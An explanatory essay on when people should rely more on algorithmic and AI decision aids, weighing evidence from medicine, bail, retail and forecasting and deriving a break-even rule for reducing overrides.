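Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, are much harder to beat than Tetlock's original experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, compares them with language models on a test called ForecastBench. The test uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

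In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in the comparison. It projected that language models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present. The best systems may now match superforecasters, but the projection can't establish this.

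Even if the models clearly beat the superforecasters on this test, the result would not measure how much forecasters underuse AI advice, because the superforecasters made their predictions without seeing the models' answers.

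## How much of the loss greater reliance would recover

The argument for raising users' trust in decision aids is that people underuse accurate aids, that this underuse causes harm, and that more trust would reduce the harm. The table gives the main estimated loss for each case.

| Case | Kind of loss | Estimated size | Design | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety alerts | Overrides | One extra drug event per 94 overrides | Expert review and comparison of outcomes | Harm to patients, mostly abnormal heart tracings |
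| Sepsis warnings | Slow, dismissed or unanswered alerts | 0 to about 12 deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients with unconfirmed alerts | Comparison of outcomes | Deaths |
| Stroke-risk scores | Departures from a guideline, including scores nobody calculated | 27 strokes per 10,000 patients a year | Simulation based on randomised trials | Predicted strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Underuse and misuse of AI predictions | About a third of the average error | Experiment | Accuracy only |
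| Breast screening | Dismissed AI marks | At most 1.55 delayed diagnoses per 1,000 women | Upper limit from a randomised trial | Cancers found between screenings |
| Nairobi clinics | Advice not followed | 0 to about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients | Randomised trial plus assumptions | Patients' health |
| Bail | Overrides | 2.4 percentage points more misconduct | Natural experiment | Missed court dates and new arrests |
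| Car-parts retailer | Overrides | 5.77% of profit | Field experiment | Money |
| Hurricane tracks | Departures from the best model | Model's error 18% smaller at three days | Forecasts scored against real storms | Accuracy only |

The table leaves out losses in which nobody saw the model's advice, such as the heart attacks that emergency doctors missed, because greater trust could not have reduced them.

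### Underuse, harm and trust

People clearly underuse some accurate aids. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they should have, and 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But people are also right to reject some aids. When the first Epic sepsis model sent an alert, the patient had sepsis only 12% of the time.

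The evidence that underuse causes harm is weaker in medicine than in the courts or the car-parts business. The estimated ranges for sepsis and the Nairobi clinics include zero, and most of the drug events were warning signs rather than injuries.

More trust may not lead to more reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does. People may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment underused the AI, though few of them thought it was inaccurate.

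Some people override an aid for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the US, many of them officers who calculate risk scores for judges. Officers in Virginia can override a recommendation in writing, but many pretrial workers said they also influenced the score, for moral, political or professional reasons. One officer counted untaxed work as employment because he thought the question was about how defendants spent their time. Evidence that the score is accurate wouldn't change such reasons. A judge who trusted the score more would also be trusting the officer's adjustments.

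### The break-even rule

The user in the earlier invented example rejects 30% of 850 pieces of correct advice and 60% of 150 pieces of wrong advice, and makes 315 errors. If a campaign to reduce overriding halved both rates, the user would reject about 128 pieces of correct advice and follow 105 pieces of wrong advice, so the errors would fall to about 233. But if only 500 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were correct, the same change would raise the errors from 350 to 425.

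With *a* again the share of advice that is right, and *r* and *w* the rates at which the user rejects right and wrong advice, overriding adds *a* × *r* errors per case and removes (1 − *a*) × *w*. A campaign that cuts both rates by the same fraction shrinks both amounts by that fraction, so it reduces total errors only if

*a* × *r* > (1 − *a*) × *w*

Reducing all overrides by the same proportion therefore helps only if more than half of them reject correct advice. In the first example, 255 of the 345 overrides (74%) reject correct advice, compared with 150 of 450 (33%) in the second.

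You can also apply the rule by comparing the user's accuracy with the aid's. When the user follows the aid, the decision is as accurate as the aid, so a uniform cut in overrides moves the user's overall accuracy towards the aid's. Halving the overrides moves it halfway, from 68.5% to about 77% with the aid that is right 85% of the time, and from 65% down to 57.5% with the aid that is right half the time. A uniform cut therefore helps people who are less accurate than their aid, but it can't make them more accurate than the aid.

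Errors are rarely equally harmful. Let *L* be the harm from rejecting correct advice and *C* the harm from following wrong advice. Cutting overrides uniformly helps only if more than *C*/(*C* + *L*) of them reject correct advice. If following wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the threshold is 75%, and the campaign in the first example would do slightly more harm than good. If rejecting correct advice is nine times as harmful as following wrong advice, as it might be with a warning of a deadly infection, the threshold falls to 10%.

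Reviewers need to examine only the overrides to apply this rule, because overriding less often doesn't change the cases in which people already follow the advice. The last column below shows the ratio of the harm from following wrong advice to the harm from rejecting right advice at which a uniform cut in overrides would stop helping.

| Overrides | Share that rejected correct advice | Break-even harm ratio |
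|---|---|---|
| Invented aid, right 85% of the time | 74% | 2.8 |
| Invented aid, right 50% of the time | 33% | 0.5 |
| Drug alerts in six Boston intensive care units | 18% | 0.23 |
| Kidney-drug alerts for outpatients | 71% | 2.4 |
| Red alerts in Nairobi clinics, leaving out neutral advice | 92% | 12 |
| Price advice on used cars | 68% | 2.1 |

In the Boston units, reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Persuading doctors to override fewer alerts would therefore help only if ignoring a correct alert did, on average, at least 4.4 times as much harm as needlessly changing an order. That is possible, since some needless changes take only a few minutes, but most of the recorded events were abnormal heart tracings.

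Reviewers approved only 29.4% of the overrides of outpatient kidney alerts, so reducing overrides uniformly would probably help. The Nairobi figure seems to support this even more strongly, but some of the rejected advice may have been too minor to affect patients.

### A test with used-car prices

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Halving both rates would raise accuracy from about 64% to 69.5%.

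The experiment also shows that a display can lead people to follow more advice, including wrong advice. The plainest display gave only the AI's overall verdict, while the fullest gave separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. People followed 77.4% of the correct advice with the fullest display, compared with 67.8% with the plainest, but they caught only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

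Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was right in three-quarters of the trials. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced accuracy.

Sometimes greater reliance would add almost as many errors as correct answers. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, a 2026 study, compared physicians' trust in AI output with whether that output was correct. For one of the models, the published percentages imply that physicians distrusted about 70 outputs, of which 37 were correct. Trusting all 70 would also have meant accepting 33 incorrect outputs, in addition to the 67 incorrect ones the physicians already trusted.

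The break-even rule assumes that people give up good and bad overrides in the same proportion. They might instead give up the ones they feel least sure about, which would help more if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. The rule also leaves out cases in which the aid gives no warning, because there is nothing to override. A doctor who trusts the aid more may search less carefully in those cases.

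### What happens when the advice is wrong

Radiologists seem more likely to overlook a cancer if they are using an AI that has missed it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. In 14 cases the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists using the AI found 39% of these cancers, while those working without it found 71%. The researchers also tracked eye movements and concluded that radiologists had searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area.

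False alarms did not have the same effect. In another 14 cases, the AI flagged something harmless, and radiologists using it correctly cleared 39% of these, compared with 21% for those without it. Both results come from a small test set in which the AI erred far more often than it would in ordinary screening. They show how radiologists respond to AI errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many cancers AI causes radiologists to miss.

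In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested how biased AI affected 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients in written cases. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia but had learned to predict age. Its explanations highlighted irrelevant features of the chest X-ray, such as bone density, yet some clinicians accepted its diagnosis.

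The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, clinicians would do worse with AI than without it if more than about a fifth of its predictions came from models as bad as the biased ones. When predictions came with explanations, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss was 9.1, so that share would rise to about a third.

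Training doctors to check AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

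Doctors who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of that loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. A chatbot that made such errors in only one case in 20 would then lower the average score by 1.4 points. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the doctors who got flawed advice would have done better with none.

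In real clinics, doctors might notice an aid's mistakes from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors recruited online. Each doctor decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

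In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors treated 89.3% of the patients with that label and 55.7% of the others. At those rates, the second group would have about 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients than the first. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but the doctors gave it to 78.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8% of the others. They also rated its effectiveness well above zero, the correct answer, for both groups.

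These doctors had no medical histories or test results to compare with the labels, and no warning that the AI might be unreliable. Doctors with more information may be better at noticing errors. In the first experiment, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable were not noticeably more influenced by its labels. This is another reason to doubt that changing people's stated opinion of an aid will change how they use it.

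In a study of skin images published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in ordinary language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to accept bad advice.

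When the physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own, they deferred to it more and their experience protected them less.

### Combinations of people and AI

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together show when greater reliance is likely to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

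People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination fell short of the AI when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54), but beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. By the break-even rule, halving their overrides of the AI would raise their accuracy with it to 71%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, and halving their overrides would lower their accuracy with it to 81.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging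 when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots, when they combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison used only 171 of the results because most of the experiments hadn't tested the AI alone.

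AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The standard in both analyses is also slightly unfair, because the better performer was chosen after the results were known and part of its lead may be luck.

Results varied widely around these averages. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who made stock decisions after seeing a language model's recommendations. They did about 10% better than the best alternative, which was either the language model alone or people using a conventional algorithm. Cutting their overrides uniformly would have removed some of that gain.

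### Child-protection screeners who caught faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that professionals can spot wrong advice in real work comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. It labelled some of the riskiest cases "mandatory", which meant screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

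A software fault then made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the screeners should have seen. Screeners investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low but only 15% of the others, so the screeners had recognised many families who needed help despite the faulty scores.

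De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could listen to the caller and look up the original records. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may be less able to catch its mistakes.

The screeners could still recognise wrong labels only to a limited extent. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. If two-thirds of the labels were correct, more than half of the overrides would have rejected correct labels. But not all of those overrides were mistakes, because the score measured only one part of the decision. For example, a caller might describe a problem that relatives had already solved, or another case might be more urgent.

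### Ways to recover the loss

Getting everyone to follow algorithmic advice more often has had little proven benefit outside the laboratory. Before elections, bail judges more often followed advice to detain defendants, but misconduct hardly changed. At Zara, franchise managers accepted more price recommendations after the company redesigned its screen, but the researchers couldn't isolate the effect on revenue.

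Hospitals could remove alerts that are usually wrong. In the Boston study of high doses, removing alerts for continuous infusions would have eliminated only three useful warnings, but the researchers did not test whether this would reduce harm to patients.

Removing advice can create new mistakes if people assume that no advice means nothing is wrong. Selective prediction, one version of this remedy, withholds the AI's advice when it is likely to be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives (missed cases).

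An aid could also show when its advice is reliable. In the invented example, suppose the aid marks 700 of its 1,000 pieces of advice as reliable, and 690 of those are right. Of the other 300, 160 are right. If the user follows all the marked advice and treats the rest as before, the total is 114 errors:

- 10 from following marked advice that was wrong
- 48 from rejecting unmarked advice that was right
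- 56 from following unmarked advice that was wrong

That is better than the 233 errors after halving all overrides or the 150 from following all the advice. But people have to respond to the marks correctly, and real displays have had mixed results. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly affect how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its advice, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

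Explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found this risk in their review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians rely on AI only when its advice is trustworthy.

Some evidence from real clinics suggests that coaching helps. The AI tool in Nairobi prevented more errors after Penda Health began coaching its clinicians. But Penda also improved the software at about the same time, and the study did not establish that coaching made patients healthier.

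Asking people to form their own opinion first might protect them from wrong advice, as the skin-image study suggests, but it might also reduce the benefit of good advice. In the 2026 trial with GPT-4, doctors who answered first had slightly lower final scores than those who saw the advice first.

The strongest evidence on outcomes concerns dividing the work between people and AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software helped assign mammograms to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. The trial didn't test the two uses separately, so its results can't show how much each contributed. But the software could reduce the number of readings without any radiologist having to trust its advice on a particular scan.
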